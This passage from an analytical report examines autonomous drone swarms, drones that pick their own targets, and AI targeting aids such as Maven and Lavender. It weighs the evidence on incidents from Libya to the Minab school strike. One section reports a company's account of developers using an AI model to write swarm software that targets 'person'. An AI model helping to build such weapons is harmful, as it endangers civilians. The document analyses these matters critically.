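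The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) said the group was running wargames and working on larger attack drones with longer ranges. Its director, Major General Steven Marks, told the Senate in March 2026 that its purpose was to "prove out a new way of warfare" (*Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, 2026). The group's 2026 budget was $225.9 million, and the Pentagon has since asked for about $54 billion, roughly 240 times as much, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). The size of the request shows how seriously the Pentagon takes autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence that a working swarm exists.

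The US military has kept reorganising its drone efforts. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

This command is still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation. Vincent quotes the command's mission as building and sustaining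 "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". This covers drones in general, so the command could fulfil it for years with salvos and individually piloted aircraft rather than swarms.

The Journal names China among the countries pursuing swarm technology, along with France, Russia and South Korea, but the analysts it consulted knew of no regular combat use by any country before the Ukrainian missions. Tollast notes that visions of Chinese swarms descending on Taiwan sometimes draw on drone light shows, which are entirely pre-programmed. Such a show demonstrates that its organisers can keep many drones in the right place at the right time, but if one drone drops out, the gap stays because no other drone has instructions to fill it.

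### Approving a task for the group

A drone swarm is semi-autonomous when a person selects every target, but its software can still choose which drone hits which target, and that choice can affect the damage. Suppose an officer approves an attack on four army trucks parked in a farmyard and sends three coordinating bombers with different loads. The one with small bombs runs low on battery, so the software assigns the truck beside the farmhouse to a bomber with a larger bomb, and the blast destroys the house.

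Each truck was a lawful target. The mistake was using that bomb on that truck, a pairing no person chose. Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expects, which depends on the size of the bomb. Three bombers and four trucks allow 12 pairings, and 25 drones with ten targets allow 250. No officer can weigh each pairing during an attack, but an officer can rule some out beforehand, for example by forbidding the large bomb within a set distance of any house. If the ICRC is right that users must be satisfied about every strike a weapon might carry out, an officer who approves a group's task should apply the same standard to every pairing the software could produce.

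Timing raises a similar problem. Swarmer's bombers decide when to release their bombs and continue until they recognise the target as destroyed. If the farmer runs out to fight the fire after the first bomb, a pilot watching a single drone could hold back the second. An operator supervising the whole group may be looking at another part of the yard, and with one transmission a minute, an order to stop could arrive too late. Kupriienko says that a person can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". This seems to conflict with the operator's power to abort, though both could be true if the operator can call off the whole mission but can't correct one drone's next move.

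Kupriienko says that whoever assigns the task remains responsible for making sure no civilians are in the area, as when firing unguided Grad rockets. This is a sound starting point because it leaves a person answerable even when software distributes the work. But a rocket crew judges the area shortly before the rockets land, while drones may search for much longer, and the judgment goes out of date as people move. Better software does not correct a bad initial judgment, and Fink and Westlake themselves warn that autonomy "does not compensate for unreliable information" and can speed up the consequences.

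A coordinated strike would also be harder to investigate. After a strike by an ordinary drone, an investigator can ask the pilot what the screen showed and why the pilot attacked, but the operator of a coordinated strike may know only the task the drones were given. To find out why the large bomb went to the truck by the farmhouse, the investigator would need the mission settings, the messages between the drones and the software version. Kupriienko says that Swarmer tries to trace every error in testing to its cause, which suggests that such records can exist. In combat, a one-way drone destroys any record it hasn't already transmitted.

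Even complete records might show only that the planner set the priorities, the operator approved the trucks and an engineer wrote the rule about low batteries, so that many people contributed to one fatal choice. Whether the officer is to blame then depends more on whether the officer knew the software could swap the loads and had a way to forbid it than on which drone dropped the bomb.

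## Drones that choose their own targets

An officer who sends out a drone can choose a specific target, a category of targets or only an area. For example, the officer can mark one ammunition truck, order an attack on any truck of that make, or order an attack on whatever moves along a road. Under the American definition, the drone is semi-autonomous only in the first case. The Harpy has selected its own targets from one category, hostile radars, since the 1990s. Since 2020, a few reports have described drones that chose soldiers, vehicles or fuel tanks as targets.

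These reports usually combine three claims, that a drone could select targets, that it did so on a particular occasion, and that someone died as a result. News coverage often treats evidence for the first as proof of all three. The table grades the evidence for the second and third claims separately. Evidence is strong if parties with no shared interest have examined the drone, its code or its flight records, but no case meets this standard. It is moderate if one party has produced physical evidence, records or an official admission, and weak if it consists of ambiguous wording or the word of one person with a commercial interest.

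| Case | What people chose | Evidence that software chose the target | Evidence that its choice killed someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, March 2020 | Not known | Weak | Weak |
| Near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | An area | Weak | Weak |
| Swedish test range, January 2026 | An area and an order of priority | Moderate | No deaths reported |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | A filling station and a type of object | Moderate | Weak, although three people certainly died |
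| Crimea, 2026 | Not known | Moderate | No deaths reported |
| Russian swarm software, 2026 | Categories, including "person" | Moderate for the design, none for use | None |

### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 forces of Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish military support, routed troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that dives on its target. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the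 passage.

These two sentences started a worldwide debate about whether killer robots had arrived, but they establish very little. The word "or" leaves unclear which kind of aircraft attacked which convoy. The panel also wrote that the drones "remotely engaged" the troops, which could equally describe an attack by a remote pilot. A drone with terminal guidance also doesn't require a data link once its pilot has marked a target. Only the word "find" clearly indicates a drone that searches for targets on its own, and it describes what the weapon could do rather than what it did on a given day.

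The panel wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but it attributed them to conventional combat drones and autonomous weapons together. It never stated outright that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, according to both the commentary that the ICRC reprints and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether such a weapon had killed anyone, but that the panel had implied it. It also quoted the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who said such an event "would represent" a new chapter in warfare, a conditional that later accounts tended to drop.

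STM's statements conflict. The Independent reported that the company had described the drone as using machine learning to select and engage targets. After the panel's report appeared, STM denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements served the company, first by helping to sell the drone and then by protecting it from a scandal, so neither settles whether the drone can strike autonomously. KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, reported that crews can operate it either manually or autonomously. If so, even an intact Kargu-2 from the battlefield would not show which mode its crew had used.

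The two passages also leave out whether the crews chose a specific target group or only an area. If they watched a particular column retreat and sent drones after it, they had selected a target group, and the Pentagon would class the drones as semi-autonomous even if each one picked its own truck. If they launched the drones over a road to attack whatever came along, they had chosen only an area. The panel is a better source than STM because it wasn't selling drones, but neither passage gives the place, time and victim of any autonomous attack.

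### The test near Chasiv Yar, 2024

The Ukrainian claim is clearer, but it comes from one man. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous quadcopters against Russian soldiers two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises the interview. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the drones were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets.

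Kokhanovskyy said the ten quadcopters had no link to their operators and sent back no video, Tom's Hardware reports. People later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed one truck.

A later flight can show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not which weapon hit them. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so other weapons could have done the damage before the test or between the attack and the inspection. The count also fits poorly with Kokhanovskyy's sales pitch that "we know everything will be dead". If each drone could attack only once, ten drones produced at most about three hits that anyone found. The other seven may have hit nothing, struck the same targets again or hit something the later flight missed.

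In this case, people chose an area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that everything found "in this particular area" would die. The software also needs criteria for what to target within an area, so someone must have chosen categories as well, if only "person" and "vehicle", but the published accounts don't list them.

The absence of civilians would not by itself have made such an order lawful, because humanitarian law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A drone that attacks every person it sees would attack them too, and without a link to an operator, nobody could have stopped it.

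Kokhanovskyy's account is technically plausible, although it seems to conflict with the Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The assessment concluded that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently and still relied on people to do so. But the task Kokhanovskyy describes is crude, because a drone ordered to attack everything hardly needs to distinguish targets.

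He sells drones, so he has a commercial reason to make them sound deadly. But he also described a practice that Ukraine officially prohibits, and he said his company had not repeated the test, which a salesman would be unlikely to invent. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. The company may have stopped for that reason or because of the prohibition.

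Reports of the test became more certain as the story spread. dev.ua wrote that it "allegedly" took place. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and probably never would. It also called the ten drones a "small swarm", though nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that they coordinated. One day after the story broke, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, described the test as "the first confirmed instance of AI systems causing human deaths in combat". The entry is labelled as AI-generated. The database entry and the magazine stories are not separate confirmations, because they all rely on the same interview.

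### The Swedish trial, January 2026

A trial on a Swedish test range shows more clearly how people and software can divide the choice. A small drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article, reports that people defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but never intervened. The original article, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn.

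People therefore chose an area and an order of priority, and the drone chose the vehicle. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, a summary by the company that supplied the software, describes onboard logic that selects targets according to "mission requirements". A list of priorities is a more detailed instruction than "attack any vehicle", but it covers only part of what a lawful attack requires. It can rank an engineering vehicle above a truck, but proportionality also depends on whether civilians are nearby, which neither the ranking nor the map would show.

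The trial is moderate evidence that software can find, rank and strike a vehicle in favourable conditions. The organisers chose what stood on the range, so the drone had little opportunity to make a serious mistake. The accounts do not report how often it ranked objects wrongly. BAE Systems Bofors, which makes the drone, did not mention the strike in its press release about the event, a three-day demonstration with about 20 technology companies.

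The trial kept a human on the loop, with a standby pilot watching and able to intervene. If jamming cut the link, the trial would lose this main safeguard. The map and the list of priorities would still work, but only as well as people had prepared them before launch.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, exploded beside a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine reported two dead and nine injured that day. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that the drone was built to choose its final target by itself.

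Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out their reasoning. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. A pilot therefore couldn't receive the video or steer by radio, so something on board must have been using the video. This inference is weak on its own, because an explosion can tear an antenna off. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable also needs no antenna, although the accounts mention no cable.

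The investigators' second finding was that the drone arrived in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This independently supports the first finding, since damage to the wreckage cannot explain the lack of signals in flight. It also counts against calling the group a swarm, because the drones were apparently not exchanging messages by radio. But it does not prove that the drones chose their own targets, because a Shahed on a preset route can also fly without a pilot, and it does not choose its target.

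Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the drones, though such a simple flight would not require them. These are small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars and are popular in robotics. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. The company denied selling the modules in Russia but said that resellers offer them widely. The drones could use the modules to analyse images in flight, but they might have done so only to navigate, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

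The software was therefore decisive. The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they had found terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing which kinds of objects it had been trained to recognise and attack. If the experts described the code correctly, the computer also picked the target. The drone's operators had programmed it to fly to a particular place, such as a filling station, look there for a suitable object, such as a propane tank, and dive on it.

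#### How far the evidence goes

Each finding has another possible explanation, but together they are good evidence that Russia was using drones of this kind. They are weaker evidence that the drone that killed three people was one of them. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones with Nvidia modules, and the article's photographs show these two but not the fatal one. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, states that investigators examined wreckage from the fatal attack as well as from others. Outsiders have only the investigators' word that the fatal drone carried the same equipment and software.

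The investigators also work for a country at war with Russia, and Ukraine gains from evidence that Russia lets machines choose targets in cities and that Western chips make this possible. That is reason to want the code examined elsewhere, but not enough to assume they invented it. Nvidia had no interest in its product being found in a Russian weapon, yet it confirmed the only part of the evidence outsiders could check. Ukraine had also found similar wreckage before 6 July.

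Earlier reporting makes the account more credible. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that AI-enabled Molniyas might escape conventional drone detection systems. Systems that detect drones by their radio signals cannot detect one that never transmits. In this case, autonomy would protect the drone from jamming and deprive people on the ground of a warning.

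#### Who chose the filling station

According to the investigators, a person chose the filling station. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported attacks on filling stations on 1 July, and *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) reported another in Zaporizhzhia on 9 July that killed one person and injured three. This series of strikes on the same kind of place within nine days also looks like a planner's decision. Whoever trained the software chose a category of object to attack there, leaving the drone to choose only the particular object.

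The phrase "fully autonomous", used in many headlines, is therefore an exaggeration. If the software could attack only propane tanks at the chosen station, it was choosing where to hit a target that a person had selected. The Pentagon would probably call such a drone semi-autonomous. If it would have dived on any propane tank it recognised, including one behind a nearby house, it was choosing targets from a category and was an autonomous weapon. The published accounts do not show whether the software limited attacks to the station.

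#### What killed the three people

The drone failed to get around a building near the station and crashed into a wall before reaching the propane tanks. Tu.no attributes the deaths to the drone's wreckage and The Insider to the blast, but both report that the drone missed its target.

On this account, the drone failed at navigation, and its software did not mistake three people for a lawful target. The drone may have recognised a tank and hit a wall on the way to it, or crashed before recognising anything. Better recognition software would not have saved the victims, and it could have made things worse by guiding the drone into a full propane tank at a filling station with people nearby.

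Autonomy may still have contributed to the deaths. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building or turned away on seeing people, but might equally have carried on, since the station was the intended target. The designers removed the link, so no pilot could make that decision. The planner had already put people at risk by choosing a city filling station, where a strike endangers anyone buying fuel. Whether the station was a lawful target depended on its military use and the expected harm to civilians, and a program trained to recognise propane tanks could not assess either.

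Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Her wording is defensible if the investigators are right about the drone's equipment, because it doesn't claim that the system chose the victims. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports a belief among experts that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That broader claim holds only for weapons that pick a target from camera images, because mines and Shaheds have long killed people with nobody in control at the last moment.

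### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine accuses Russia of testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and has also been running its own tests. According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times in an interview published on 31 July that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets.

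This is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's story, because Fedorov had run the ministry and was describing a current programme that seems to conflict with Ukraine's stated policy. He is also an enthusiast for military robots. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, a summary of the same interview, quotes his argument that they save soldiers' lives. In that summary, drones that attack on their own belong to the "next stage" of military development. The two accounts are compatible if the Crimean tests are small and early, but would be hard to reconcile if Ukraine were already using such drones routinely.

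Almost everything needed to judge the tests is missing, including the type of drone, the number of flights, the kinds of targets and the error rate. It is also unclear whether people chose a specific place, as in Zaporizhzhia, or only an area, as near Chasiv Yar. The difference matters more than it does on the front line because civilians live and drive in Crimea. An order to attack every vehicle within a few kilometres would be far more dangerous for civilians on a Crimean road than in a ruined town that most residents have left.

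Meduza notes that there have been no reports of deaths from these attacks, but deaths may have gone unreported. If the drones send back no video, their operators may not know what they hit. Russia controls the territory, so outside investigators cannot easily examine the wreckage or interview witnesses. The Zaporizhzhia findings became public because the drones fell in a city where Ukraine could collect them and had strong reasons to publish what it found.

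### Russian developers of swarm software

The drones in the last case are not known to have flown. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes a small group of developers in Russia who had used Claude since mid-May to write software for a swarm of attack drones. By Anthropic's account, the design would have let the drones select targets and detonate with no human in the loop. The developers tested parts of the software in simulation and on real circuit boards. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to them.

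Anthropic could see what the developers asked for, which investigators working from wreckage rarely can. Those requests are better evidence of the developers' intentions than a damaged computer is, so the evidence for the design is fairly good. But it comes from one company, which has a reason to show that its monitoring works, and it contains no sign that the swarm ever flew, let alone under jamming or fire.

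The developers chose target categories, including "person". That is a much looser instruction than "propane tank at this filling station", because it covers nearly everyone a drone might encounter in a war zone, many of them civilians. The software also sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic mentions no third class for civilians. If there was none, the swarm would have had to classify a farmer as either "enemy" or "friendly".

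It is uncertain who the software was for. Anthropic judged that the developers were freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state body, and found that eight of the group's nine accounts had done only ordinary commercial work. The developers claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes, which Anthropic could not verify. Either the Russian state was paying for a weapon meant to pick out people by itself, or a few freelancers had tested parts of one without government backing and falsely claimed the funding to attract customers.

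## Target selection by software and the Minab school strike

Far more strikes have involved targeting software than drones that choose their own targets. The evidence for such drones comes from a handful of incidents, while US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran within 38 days with the help of a system that proposes targets to officers, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. This software does not count as an autonomous weapon because a person approves each strike. The danger to civilians depends on the data behind its proposals and on how closely people check them.

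### From data to a proposed target

Suppose an army wants to strike the depot that supplies the ammunition trucks in the earlier examples. It has a satellite photograph of trucks at a loading bay, intercepted radio calls from the same spot and a ten-year-old database entry listing the site as an ammunition store. Analysts could find and compare these records by hand, but targeting software links them by their shared location, ranks the site against other possible targets and shows it to an officer as a proposal, sometimes with a suggested weapon.

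People can reject the proposal at several points. Analysts check the intelligence, military lawyers go through the target list and a commander decides whether to strike. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, US doctrine does not require "target vetting", which tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.

Skipping that check is risky because records that agree may all rely on a single source. An analyst may have labelled the trucks in the photograph as ammunition transports only because the database described the site as an ammunition store. If the army had left years ago and a furniture company had moved in, the old entry and the new photograph's label would still agree, and the officer would count them as two pieces of evidence even though the label was based on the entry.

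Officials and critics describe the purpose of this software differently. Hawkins, a US military spokesman quoted in Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare*, said that AI produces "points of interest" and helps analysts narrow down what to look at. In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein said that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Both descriptions can be right, because an analyst with less footage to watch gets through more targets in a day, and commanders decide whether to use the time saved for closer checks or for more strikes.

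### Maven

The American system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot scheme that began in 2017 and applied AI to drone footage. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in it, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports.

US forces in Iran used the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, explains that planners work through a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets and help rank the ways of hitting them by the fuel and munitions each would need. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon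 had relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

Nobody outside the US government can tell how many of the targets in Iran came from the software. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces also struck roughly 1,000 targets that day, and at least some of those probably came from lists that people had spent years compiling. The article may have confused the number of targets struck with the number Claude suggested.

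Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs the war. He has said that AI helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds, the Washington Institute reports. Software can plausibly gather and sort records that fast, but nobody can judge in seconds whether a building still has a military use unless someone has already checked and recorded the answer correctly.

Maven was poor at recognising objects when the Pentagon last released figures. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put its accuracy at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The data are old by the standards of image recognition, and today's version is probably much better. The data also measure a narrower skill than judging the depot requires, since software can recognise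 a truck perfectly without identifying what the building behind it is used for.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel has for years used AI-assisted systems named Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets, according to the Washington Institute. Most of the public detail comes from *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Gospel proposes buildings as targets, while Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

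Early in the war, the officers said, Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A 20-second check that the target was a man would have caught few of these errors, because most men in Gaza are not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 figure is not a death toll.

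The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently. Both accounts describe a tool that combines data about individuals, but they differ on whether it rates those people and whether the analysts' examination is more than cursory. The officers' account is credible because they had direct knowledge and nothing obvious to gain, but no outsider has examined the system, and the officers are the only source for the figures on review time and errors.

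### The arithmetic of speed

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A single team reviewing every target that day would have had that long for each. Twenty teams working in parallel without a break would have had about 29 minutes per target. The number of teams is not public, so the table shows the time per target for several possible numbers.

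| Teams reviewing around the clock | Time per target, first day (1,000 targets) | Time per target, first 38 days (13,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 7 hours |

These times are the most that a given number of teams could spend on each target during the strikes, and they exclude any earlier review. Albergotti's sources say that CENTCOM maintains a target list that the United States has built up over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Twenty teams working for the full 48 hours could add at most 58 minutes per target. Someone may also have spent days on the same site years earlier.

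Preparing targets in advance gives people time to check them, but the information ages in the meantime. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. The information on these was presumably fresher, but reviewers had less time to check each one. O'Connor writes that by July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. From then on, a larger share of targets had to come from new data, so the speed of the software mattered more.

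Witnesses raised the problem of time at a hearing on military AI held by Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Washington on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots similarly objects that decision-support systems leave only a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out.

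The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But the directive regulates weapons, while Mysyshyn is concerned with the recommendation a commander receives before anyone chooses a weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy named "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force.

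Mysyshyn lists both time and information, and information may matter more. An analyst could study an old database entry for hours without learning that the site had become a school, but could notice a playground in a current photograph in far less than 29 minutes.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during classes. Most later accounts put the number of missiles at two, while Associated Press (2026) reported at least one.

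Evidence gathered by Amnesty International indicates that guided weapons struck the school building directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The attackers appear to have aimed at the school as though it were another building of the naval base, rather than hit it with a stray missile.

The Minab prosecutor's final count, the most detailed death toll, is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Amnesty also puts the total at 156. Earlier figures were mostly higher. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported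 at least 175. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children, according to the US broadcaster KEYT. The prosecutor's count is the best available because it is later and breaks the dead down by group, and because an Iranian official would have had little reason to lower the number. Many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead pupils.

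Satellite images show that the school had been separate from the neighboring IRGC naval base for about a decade. The building stands less than 100 yards from the base and was once inside its perimeter. Livingstone, citing Amnesty, writes that a wall between the two appeared sometime from 2013 to 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that its play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Amnesty International (2026) published an image from 1 December 2025, less than three months before the strike, that shows people standing in front of the school and what seems to be fresh paint on its walls and grounds.

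Analysts did not need a satellite to find the school either. It had an official website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The evidence that the missiles were American is also strong, although the Trump administration has not directly accepted blame. Footage shows a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The Israeli military told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. Two US officials told The Intercept that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack. President Trump said in March that Iran was responsible, and on 24 June he still said, "I don't think it was us." But that same month he said, "Nobody did that on purpose", which makes little sense as a description of an Iranian attack.

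Cooper has testified that the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. If this means that the school was part of the base, the images contradict it, and being next to a base does not make a school a lawful target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that Iran used schools to launch attacks. Such use could make a school a lawful target, but no evidence has emerged that anyone launched attacks from this one.

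### The target record

The physical evidence shows what the missiles hit, but the accounts of why US forces aimed there come almost entirely from unnamed officials. Several news organisations have reported similar explanations from such officials, so the outline is credible, though the details are less certain.

CENTCOM fired on coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database that still listed the school as part of the IRGC compound, according to Crust News's summary of reporting by The New York Times. Reuters' sources likewise said the officials who prepared the targets appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

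According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.

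The New York Times reported that the satellite imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the play area all existed by then, and a careful look should have shown that the building no longer belonged to the base, so the age of the imagery alone does not explain the mistake. The more serious fault was probably the database label, which was older than the imagery and which reviewers seem to have accepted. Albergotti's sources call the changes in the images subtle, and a reviewer who already believed the compound was a naval base would have had little reason to look for them.

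CNN's sources said that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. This is a different failure from the lost note, but the two accounts are compatible. Commanders may have known that some of the information was stale without knowing that this particular building was a school. In that case they could have asked for new photographs of every target close to civilian buildings, or postponed striking those targets for a few days, since a naval compound would still have been there a week later.

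Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that staffing cuts had contributed to the strike, together with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI, according to a summary of Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation. The summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), comes from a newsletter hostile to the administration and describes the military's civilian-protection office as "gutted".

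The cuts are a plausible cause, because an office that protects civilians has more reason to check what stands beside a target than a planner with hundreds of targets to prepare. But somebody had already found the school in 2019. More staff would have helped only if they could have seen the note, or had searched for the school again and had the power to take it off the list.

### Maven's part in the strike

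Two accounts of AI's role seem to contradict each other. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. The compound would have been a "deliberate target", which is one chosen in advance, and planners had probably listed it long before the war. The Pentagon uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new photographs, or search the web, far faster than a person.

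By the autumn, officials were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. They are better placed to know than Albergotti's sources, because they took part in the review and spoke months later, when it was nearly complete. But the two accounts are compatible. People probably created the wrong record and failed to correct it. Others may then have relied on Maven to assemble and rank the targets, and assumed that anything in the system had already been checked. If so, the software added no new error, but it gave high priority to a target based on an old one and made the information look current.

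"Overreliance on AI" could also mean something worse, for example that Maven recommended the school building as a separate target, or that its image analysis confirmed the building as military. No public evidence shows that either happened. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is overstated because AI is one of four causes on the list.

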